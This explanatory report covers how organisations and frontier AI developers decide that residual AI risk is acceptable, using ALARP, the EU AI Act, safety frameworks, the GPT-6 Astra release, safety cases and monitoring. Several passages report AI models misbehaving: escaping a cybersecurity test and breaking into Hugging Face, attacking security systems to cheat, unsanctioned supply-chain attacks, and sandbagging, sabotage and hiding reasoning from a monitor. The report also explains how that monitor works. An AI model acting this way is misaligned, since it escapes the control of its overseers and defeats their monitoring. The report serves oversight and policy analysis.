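The principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) comes from British safety law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This test favours safety more than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison does, and it still applies after an organisation has met its numerical risk limit.

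In the insurance example, the average compensation was $5,000 for each missed message. At that figure, the evening texts were worth more than their $40,000 cost when the clinic missed 30 messages a year, so they pass both tests. If the clinic misses only 10, the texts prevent five of those misses, which saves $25,000. An ordinary cost–benefit analysis would then reject the texts, because they cost 1.6 times as much as they save. Under ALARP, the clinic would probably still have to buy them. The law does not fix a ratio for gross disproportion, but 1.6 to 1 is unlikely to count as one.

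ALARP also limits how much the clinic must spend on reducing risk. Suppose a second nurse would cost $120,000 a year and cut the misses that remain after the texts from 15 to about 10. The cost would be more than four times the value of the harm prevented, so the clinic could make a reasonable case for refusing. But this case depends heavily on valuing each missed message at $5,000, which may be too low because not every injured patient claims compensation. At $20,000 per missed message, the second nurse would cost only slightly more than the value of the harm prevented.

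The methods disagree about the clinic's two possible results:

| Method | 10 missed a year | 30 missed a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit of 20 | Passes | Fails |
| Comparison with the existing process | Passes | Passes in total, but is worse for patients who write vaguely |
| Risk matrix | Same colour as 30 | Same colour as 10 |
| ALARP | Probably fails until the clinic sends the texts | Fails until the clinic sends the texts |

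An organisation can combine numerical limits with the principle of reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. It applies ALARP to risks between those limits.

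These limits are for industrial hazards, but applying them to the clinic shows that the average risk can be within the limits while some patients face a much higher one. Suppose the clinic has 100,000 patients and one missed message in 30 leads to a death. With 30 missed messages a year, the average patient's risk is 1 in 100,000, well within the middle range. But if 29 of those 30 messages come from 5,000 patients who describe their symptoms vaguely, the risk to each of them is about 1 in 5,000, twice the upper limit.

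### What Article 9(5) requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge residual risk but does not specify how. In the 2024 text on the AI Act Explorer, Article 9(5) requires measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes that judgment, but the duty falls on the provider, so the provider judges first, and a regulator or court may disagree later.

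Two other paragraphs of Article 9 affect that judgement. Under Article 9(8), the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. Article 9(3) limits the whole Article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this excludes serious risks that nobody knows how to reduce, which is odd for a rule about unacceptable risks.

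The draft European standard prEN 18228, from CEN-CENELEC, also "does not specify acceptable risk levels", but it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptability. It makes management responsible for the policy behind the criteria, and has separate processes for setting criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. It does not cover risks to the organisation itself, so a vendor could not cite its insurance as a reason to accept a risk to patients.

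prEN 18228 is still a draft. On 7 May 2026, CEN-CENELEC submitted it for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies and others comment, and publication is listed for 30 March 2027. Germany's public enquiry on the CEN-CENELEC text closed on 11 November. Under a temporary measure to speed up AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) allow a standard to skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, with comments held over for the next version. If prEN 18228 takes this route, objections to its lack of levels may have to wait for a second edition.

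A related standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further ahead. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced its listing in the EU's Official Journal on 19 October. Once the Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers cannot yet rely on that presumption for prEN 18228. Even after it is listed, they would have to defend the levels they chose themselves.

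### Whether cost may count

Legal scholars disagree about how far providers must go before they may call a risk acceptable. The Commission's original 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) drew on the history of medical devices to argue against this requirement.

In 2010 the Commission objected to a medical device standard, EN ISO 14971, because it treated "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP. The standards body then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce every risk without considering cost. The organisations that certify devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost calculations in a separate document. This is evidence that a rule against considering cost can lead manufacturers to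 hide their cost calculations, although it does not show that the devices became less safe.

Parliament's amendments would have required risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The legislators dropped "as far as possible" but did not adopt "reasonably". The final text requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible".

Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the result as a form of ALARP. Under a more lenient reading, ordinary cost–benefit analysis applies. Supporters of this reading point out that the legislators removed the stricter wording, that Article 9 calls for "appropriate" measures, and that the Act also aims to support innovation. The arguments against it are that "technically feasible" does not refer to cost, and that the final text lacks the reasonableness test for acceptability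 that Parliament proposed.

The difference matters if the clinic's vendor is deciding whether to build the evening texts into its product. If the texts would cut missed messages from 10 to five, a vendor following ordinary cost–benefit analysis could leave them out, but one following ALARP probably could not. A vendor required to reduce risk as far as possible might also have to add the second nurse's check, and then a check by a third nurse.

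The wording seems to let providers consider cost less when designing a system than when adding later controls, which Article 9(5) requires only "where appropriate". That suggests a provider should hesitate to reject a feasible design change as too expensive. But the duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so no court has had to choose between the readings.

### Weighing rights against benefits

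Scholars also disagree about whether a provider may accept more risk because its system is useful. EU medical device law expressly lets manufacturers weigh a device's risks against its benefits to patients. Article 9 has no such clause, so some scholars conclude that providers cannot take usefulness into account. Others reply that the word "acceptable" is broad enough to cover usefulness, and that a tool that helps diagnose cancer should not have to meet the same standard as one that calculates bonuses.

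Deciding what residual risk to accept is harder when fundamental rights are at stake. A 1% chance of injury is better than a 2% chance, but a particular act of discrimination is either lawful or unlawful. If a hiring tool unlawfully rejects a woman, its fair treatment of a thousand other applicants does not help her. Critics of the Act therefore argue that it should not treat violations of rights as a risk to be reduced to an acceptable level.

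EU law allows interferences with rights if they have a legal basis, pursue a legitimate aim, and are necessary and proportionate. An interference that meets these conditions does not violate the right. Interferences and violations are easy to confuse. VDE writes that providers need criteria for when possible violations of rights are acceptable, whereas the CEN-CENELEC draft has an annex on criteria for "interferences".

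Only some benefits can therefore count. An employer could defend a strength test for firefighters that more women than men fail, if the job needs that strength and no fairer test would do. But the employer could not defend a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 6% of women and 3% of men by showing that it saves $200,000 a year in recruiters' time. A provider that weighs total benefits against total harms would miss this difference.

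### Adding up different harms

Article 9(5) covers overall residual risk because several tolerable risks can be intolerable together. Suppose wrong rankings, outages, lost messages and misread names each cause the clinic to miss eight urgent messages a year. Each is well below the limit of 20, but the total is 32. The risks may also make each other worse, since a nurse who faces a backlog after an outage will probably overlook more messages.

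The clinic can add these numbers because they all count the same harm. To include a leak of patients' messages, it needs a common unit, such as dollars. At $5,000 each, 15 missed messages a year come to $75,000. Suppose the clinic also expects a leak affecting 10,000 patients once in 30 years. If it values the harm at $100 a patient, the leak averages about $33,000 a year and is the smaller risk, but at $300 a patient it averages $100,000 and is the larger one. The right price depends on how much people value their privacy, which more testing would not show. The clinic can at least show the harms separately, state the prices it used, and check whether a different price would change its decision.

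Article 9(5) requires the residual risk from each hazard to be acceptable, as well as the overall residual risk, so a single unacceptable risk is enough to fail it. ISO 14971 gives medical device makers more freedom. If a residual risk fails their criteria and they cannot practicably reduce it further, they may consider whether the device's medical benefits outweigh it.

The argument for a veto is that adding up gains and losses can let small gains for many people outweigh a terrible loss for a few. Engineers sometimes rule this out from the start with goals such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life", an example from Ziosi and colleagues. The argument against a veto is that it leaves out the harm that occurs without the new system, so a clinic that rejected the tool for missing 30 messages would go back to missing 200.

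A provider can also weaken a veto by dividing its hazards into narrower ones, just as staff can change a colour in a matrix. If the limit is 20 missed messages per hazard, 30 missed messages fail when counted as one hazard but can pass when split among four. To prevent this, the criteria could group hazards by the harm they cause. The case for a veto is strongest when the harm is severe or irreversible and falls on people who would be safer without the system, and weakest when whatever the system would replace is more dangerous to those people.

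### Who sets the limit and who bears the risk

In all of these methods, someone has to choose the limit, the price of harm or the comparison, and that person often benefits from the system. The vendor earns $100,000 a year from the clinic, and the clinic handles its messages more efficiently. Patients bear the risk, particularly those who describe their symptoms badly. Patients did not choose the tool and may not be able to change clinics.

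Regulators can answer part of this objection by setting the limit themselves, as the Health and Safety Executive did. Those who profit from the limit then no longer choose it, but a regulator would need data on many different uses of AI. In Europe, prEN 18228 leaves providers to set the limits. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies draft such standards.

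Organisations can also consult the people at risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted affected people to have a meaningful say in judging which risks are acceptable. Parliament's draft would have involved "experts and external stakeholders" where relevant, but Article 9(5) as adopted does not mention them. An organisation can still overrule the people it consults. Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to stop its welfare-fraud project, but the city ran its pilot anyway.

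Disclosing the remaining risk lets people object or go elsewhere, and gives journalists and regulators something to check. It helps least where people have no alternative. For example, if a patient reads the notice at the only clinic in town and keeps going there, that doesn't show that the risk is fair.

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, try to build these concerns into the definition of acceptable risk. They write about autonomous robots that keep learning after their release, so that designers cannot foresee everything the robots will do. In their view, the residual risk is acceptable only if it is limited and justified, and if the assessment remains open to revision.

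Limiting the risk means setting credible bounds on the harm, which includes asking how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the effects are reversible, and whether small harms could accumulate. A frequent failure may be tolerable if people can easily repair the damage, while a catastrophic one may not be, even if it is very unlikely. Justifying the risk means considering who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress. The assessment has to be revised as circumstances change. For example, playground equipment that was once safe now burns children in hotter summers.

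The clinic's 15 missed messages are within its limit, but they are harder to justify because nearly all of them come from patients who write vaguely. The clinic could argue that these patients were worse off before, when it delayed about 20 of their messages a year. It could also offer them a phone line and ask some of them to help set the next limit.

van Lier and colleagues improve on a bare number by asking who has the power to accept the risk, but they do not settle who should have it. They want the decision to be publicly justifiable, which a clinic might take to mean anything from a notice on its website to a vote among its patients. They also want risks reduced as far as reasonably possible, which brings back the dispute over cost. Nor can later revision make up for a limit that was too loose at the start. If a missed message costs a patient a leg in the first month, a review in the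 sixth protects only the patients who write after it.

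## How frontier AI developers decide on release

The clinic can state its limit as a number because someone can count missed messages. A developer deciding whether to release a model that might help a terrorist make a pathogen has nothing similar to count, and a single failure could kill thousands of people. Most developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) therefore base their rules on what a model can do, and publish them in frontier safety frameworks. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and a company first tried it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such frameworks.

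### From a dangerous capability to a decision

The frameworks differ in detail but follow much the same sequence. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) it has six steps:

1. Define the capability. OpenAI tracks three: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It looks for ways a model could contribute to "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
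2. Test for it. Every covered model takes a set of automated tests, and experts may then examine it for longer. They use a version that rarely refuses requests, with the best tools available, because an attacker would also look for ways around refusals.
3. Compare the results with a threshold. OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that suggest a model has reached one. A group of its own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges all the evidence, so the score alone does not settle the matter.
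4. Apply the safeguards that the threshold calls for.
5. Reassess. Staff report how the harm could still happen, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains.
6. Decide. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

Each capability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model with High cyber capability can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical cyber capability can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. It needs safeguards even during development, because it could do damage from inside the company.

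### What a capability threshold leaves out

An invented example shows how a capability threshold differs from a limit on risk. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain attack and one succeeds. A new model would raise the success rate to one in 100, adding nine successful attacks a year. Safeguards that stop the model from helping in 95% of attempts would cut that increase to 0.45 a year, or about one extra successful attack every two years.

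A capability threshold concerns the rise from one in 1,000 to one in 100, which the developer can estimate before release by setting tasks for the model or for people using it. A threshold can also give a warning early enough to build the safeguards. A limit on risk would concern the 0.45. To calculate that, the developer would need to know how many people will try and how often the safeguards will fail, and nobody has good data on attacks that have never happened.

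But if ten times as many people tried, the same model would add 4.5 successful attacks a year without crossing any new threshold. The developer has to account for that increase when it reassesses the safeguards, but the frameworks are vague on this point. OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no figure for what is sufficient. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers the 2025 text clearly better than its predecessor, but objects that it specifies no level of assurance for the safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment".

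OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Even if every careful developer adopted this rule, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

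### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The company reserves its strictest measures for "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

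| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | Capability thresholds, with separate lists of what Anthropic will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do | High and Critical, for three capabilities | Critical and tracked capability levels |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Internal safety and compliance councils |
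| How it states residual risk | In words, in regular risk reports | In words, in a report on the safeguards | In words, as a decision on acceptability |
| What would stop it | Its own judgement, with no general promise to pause alone | Inadequate safeguards stop release at High and development at Critical | An inadequate safety argument stops release |

All three companies make the final decision themselves, and none sets a numerical limit on residual risk like the clinic's limit of 20 missed messages. They differ most in what they say would make them stop.

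### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy was the first of the frameworks, and its best-known promise was to pause training if the company's safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argues in the revised policy that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

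Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without clear-cut thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Anthropic's argument is strongest against a long pause, during which rivals could overtake it. A short pause seems to set a developer back less. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and still released its next major model in September. The argument also doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is, so it could justify continuing at a 1% or a 20% risk of catastrophe as long as less careful rivals keep going. The original promise would have ruled out that reasoning in advance. But if Anthropic already expected to break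 the promise under pressure, keeping it in the policy would have misled anyone who relied on it.

### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's own pause came shortly before its first release of a model with a Critical rating. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI was also dealing with an incident in which its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

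On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The model came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

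The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to build working attacks from known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, also reports a large improvement. Success on the "Hard" challenges of one test suite rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

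#### What the framework required

The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update it before any model reached that level. In August OpenAI promised a revision, but it does not appear to have published one by early December.

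Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on what counts as specifying a standard. On a generous reading, the security and monitoring requirements it announced in August were the standard, and OpenAI held back the work that did not yet meet them. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had a complete Critical standard, but it continued smaller-scale training. The safeguards could be good on either reading, but outsiders had no earlier text to check them against, because OpenAI wrote the requirements and decided it had met them within the same four weeks.

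#### The safeguards and the release conditions

OpenAI had to protect against people misusing Astra and against Astra attacking something without instructions. To prevent misuse, it trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, added automated filters, and made the model more cautious with accounts that looked risky. It planned to give the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. To catch unauthorised actions, it monitors all external use of Astra with tools. The monitor reads the model's written reasoning and actions, and can stop a task.

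Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would still be a poor defence, because someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting at least one harmful answer if attempts were independent. The filters and account checks therefore have to catch most of what the model lets through, and the refusal rate does not measure how often they do.

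The evidence on Astra's own behaviour is mixed. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 28 September that, in different simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model can improve on its developer's tests and still get worse in situations those tests do not cover. OpenAI had already amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

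Monitoring is supposed to catch what training misses, but it has become harder. OpenAI was relying on a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, but according to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. In most of these cases, researchers had told the model to hide, so the results do not show that it would do so unprompted.

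#### What the UK institute found

On 17 November OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, and also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026)).

Two weeks later the UK institute published a test of both Astra models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, before an unrelated technical problem stopped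 its last run.

The method behind the rule of three also works for a run of successes. A model with a true success rate of *p* succeeds 12 times in a row with probability *p*^12. This probability is 5% when *p* is about 78%, so twelve straight successes support a success rate of at least about 78% on this network.

The test results support much weaker conclusions about other networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

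The models also ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the test supports OpenAI's Critical rating but provides no evidence that the safeguards justify release. That part of OpenAI's decision rests on other tests.

### Use inside the company

A model can do harm before the public gets access to it. Staff use new models to write code and run experiments, sometimes giving them access to valuable systems. The Hugging Face break-in began with an internal test. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability.

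Before releasing Astra in September, OpenAI encrypted the model's saved versions, required it to pass an alignment test before staff could use it, and limited its initial deployment. In August, OpenAI also began requiring monitoring of all use of Astra with tools. Before the Hugging Face incident, it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run with tools.

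The new system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert was a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after the activity is detected. OpenAI estimates that monitoring increases the computing needed for the activity it covers by about 20%, so a company under pressure has a reason to monitor less.

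### What the EU and California require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Companies that sign it must explain in advance how they will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. They normally do this with risk tiers, which must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. A company may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing for a safety margin.

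The margin allows for test errors, later improvements in the model's abilities, and safeguards that people may get around. Suppose a tier begins at 60% on a test and a model scores 52%. If better prompts and tools have typically added ten points to earlier models' scores after release, the developer should treat this model as having reached the tier.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, gives a similar example. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. The highest of the framework's three cyber tiers has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold, so Astra appears to have reached that tier. To comply with the Code's rule about an unreached tier, OpenAI would have to add a fourth tier for a cyber capability even more dangerous than Critical.

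On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Companies that have not signed the Code must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in another way.

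California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law also gives companies a reason to make weak or vague commitments, which are harder to violate.

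OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. It covers smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework* does, starting with single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the instruction to halt development at the Critical level is in the *Preparedness Framework*, so California may not be able to fine OpenAI for ignoring it.

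### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria to measure how much companies had committed themselves to. The criteria cover how each company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and how it organises its decision-making. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the relevant text, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement.

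Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are only partly due to criteria that no company meets. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

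The criteria come from a proposal by Campos and colleagues that draws on aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Campos also co-wrote the study, so the researchers were partly judging companies against their own standard. The scores depend on subjective judgements and measure whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. A company might also do more or less than it has written down. The ranking is now out of date because the study appeared in December 2025, before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and OpenAI published its second framework.

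The finding about vague wording still holds, and anyone can check it in the texts. The Astra decision also illustrates it. A reader of OpenAI's framework in July 2026 could have predicted that a Critical model would trigger a halt, but not how much work would stop, how long the halt would last, or what would end it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, in the definition used by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. It links each claim to the evidence for it, so a reader can see what the decision depends on. The clinic's might look like this:

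| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool misses at most 50 urgent messages a year | 3,000 test cases without a miss | The vendor changes the model, or the messages differ from the test cases |
| The nurse catches at least 40% of those | Urgent messages planted near the bottom of the list | The planted messages are easier than real ones |
| The evening texts catch half of the rest | A count of patients' replies during a trial | Fewer patients reply |
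| The clinic therefore misses about 15 a year, within its limit of 20 | The three claims above | Any of the three fails |

Stelling and colleagues distinguish three main kinds of argument that a developer can make for a frontier model: the model is unable to cause a given harm, controls would prevent it from doing so, or it is unlikely to try. Inability is the easiest argument to make. Once OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, it could no longer use that argument for cyberattacks and had to rely on the other two.

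Safety cases are common in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where a design may stay in use for decades. Frontier models change within months, and their new abilities can surprise even their developers. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of older industries.

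The method is still useful when models change rapidly. If the clinic's vendor updates its model, the table shows that the first claim needs new evidence, while the count of patients' replies may still be valid. Claims that nobody can yet test well, such as the claim that a model would not hide its intentions, are a greater problem. Laying out the argument neatly doesn't make these claims easier to test, and may make the argument look stronger than it is.

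Older industries have also produced bad safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. A company that hopes to release a model next week has an even stronger reason to look only for evidence that the model is safe. Safety cases are therefore more useful if someone outside the company tries to refute them.

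### Giving outsiders a say

Outside testers can already affect a release. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its launch. It tested an early version with the automated biological filters turned off and found that the model itself rarely refused requests to help evade screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the change strengthened a second line of defence. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before release, which would have left little time to fix a deeper problem.

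OpenAI has since invited assessors to work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors, and sets out rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors can see more than outside testers, but under the *Preparedness Framework* the company's leadership still makes the final decision on release.

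A government could make such checks compulsory. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls on behalf of OpenAI for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more detailed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and it would let the government block risky training. It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

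The proposal addresses Anthropic's own objection to pausing alone, because a law would also stop its American competitors. The law would not bind developers in China or elsewhere unless their governments agreed to similar rules. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic can pay for evaluators and wait three months more easily than a new competitor can. Rules that apply only above a high capability threshold would spare most small companies, but someone would have to set the threshold, and the largest developers know the most about how to test for it.

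Officials with the power to block training might also use it for political ends, or approve whatever the developer recommends because they lack the staff to check. Amodei's 90-day waiting period avoids some of these problems because, once the rule applies, it does not depend on anyone's judgement of a particular model. But when the 90 days end, an official with the power to block the next step would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

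## Monitoring and the events that reopen a decision

The clinic's medical director accepted the risk of 15 missed messages a year based on tests of one version of the tool, using messages from adults, with a nurse rereading the low-ranked ones. If any of these conditions changes, the evidence may no longer support the approval, even if everyone has followed the rules.

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or surroundings that makes earlier test results less reliable. It can happen even if nobody changes the software. More relatives may start writing for patients, so the tool receives more of the messages it handles worst. The right response to the same message can also change. Before 2020 a nurse might have treated "I can't smell anything" as routine, but in the first months of Covid-19 it was a warning sign. The nurses' habits can also change as they come to trust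 the tool.

### Scheduled reviews and triggers

An organisation needs to review a system both on fixed dates and when something happens. Under Govern 1.5, NIST expects it to decide how often the scheduled reviews take place and who is responsible for them. Scheduled reviews catch changes that are too gradual to notice otherwise. For example, if the clinic's urgent messages grow by 1% a month, there will be 27% more after two years. But if the vendor replaces the model a week after a six-monthly review, nobody will look at the new one for almost half a year unless the replacement triggers a review.

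The conditions in the clinic's acceptance record supply most of its triggers:

| What changes | Example at the invented clinic | What the clinic can no longer rely on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | An outbreak brings messages about a new illness | The vendor's test, which had no such messages |
| Users | Agency staff replace half of the nurses | The measured share of the tool's misses that nurses catch |
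| Scale | The clinic takes over another practice | The estimate of 15 missed messages a year |
| Connected tools | The tool gains the ability to answer patients | The assumption that a wrong ranking only delays a message |
| Law | A new rule requires a human to read every message first | The judgement that the current process is lawful |
| Underlying model | The vendor switches to a newer language model | All the test results |
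| Incident or near miss | A patient with sepsis waits until the next day | Possibly nothing, but the cause may be fixable |
| News from elsewhere | Another clinic finds that the tool misreads messages in capitals | The belief that the test covered the main types of message |

The law can change abruptly. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, also banned some systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban can cover a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A company that approved an image generator in June 2026 therefore had to review that decision before the ban began to apply on 2 December.

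A trigger can reopen only part of a decision. After hiring agency nurses, the clinic could repeat its check with planted urgent messages without repeating the vendor's test. The manager who hires the nurses may never have seen the acceptance record, so someone has to be responsible for noticing each kind of change.

### What NIST and the EU AI Act require

Seven outcomes in the NIST framework deal directly with monitoring. Most of the detail below comes from suggestions in the Playbook chapters on Measure and Manage.

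| Outcome | What to collect | What to review | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure 2.4 | Inputs, outputs and error rates in use; correct answers as they become known | Differences from the results before deployment | Set alerts; warn users when outputs may be unreliable |
| Measure 3.1 | Feedback from users and communities; response times to errors | Performance against simpler methods and human staff | Keep track of known, unexpected and emerging risks |
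| Measure 3.2 | Signs of risks that have no good metric, such as user research and reports from people who hunt for flaws | How often the problem occurs and how serious it is | Name someone to track it; use the findings in the next go/no-go decision |
| Measure 3.3 | Problem reports and appeals | Their type, number and results, and whether people know they can appeal | Build the findings into the system's evaluation |
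| Manage 2.2 | Signs of drift, including feedback about changes to the deployment | Whether the system is still useful and within the risk tolerance | Choose among the four risk responses |
| Manage 2.3 | Signs of a risk nobody had identified | Whether the response plans would work | Respond, recover and, if necessary, deactivate |
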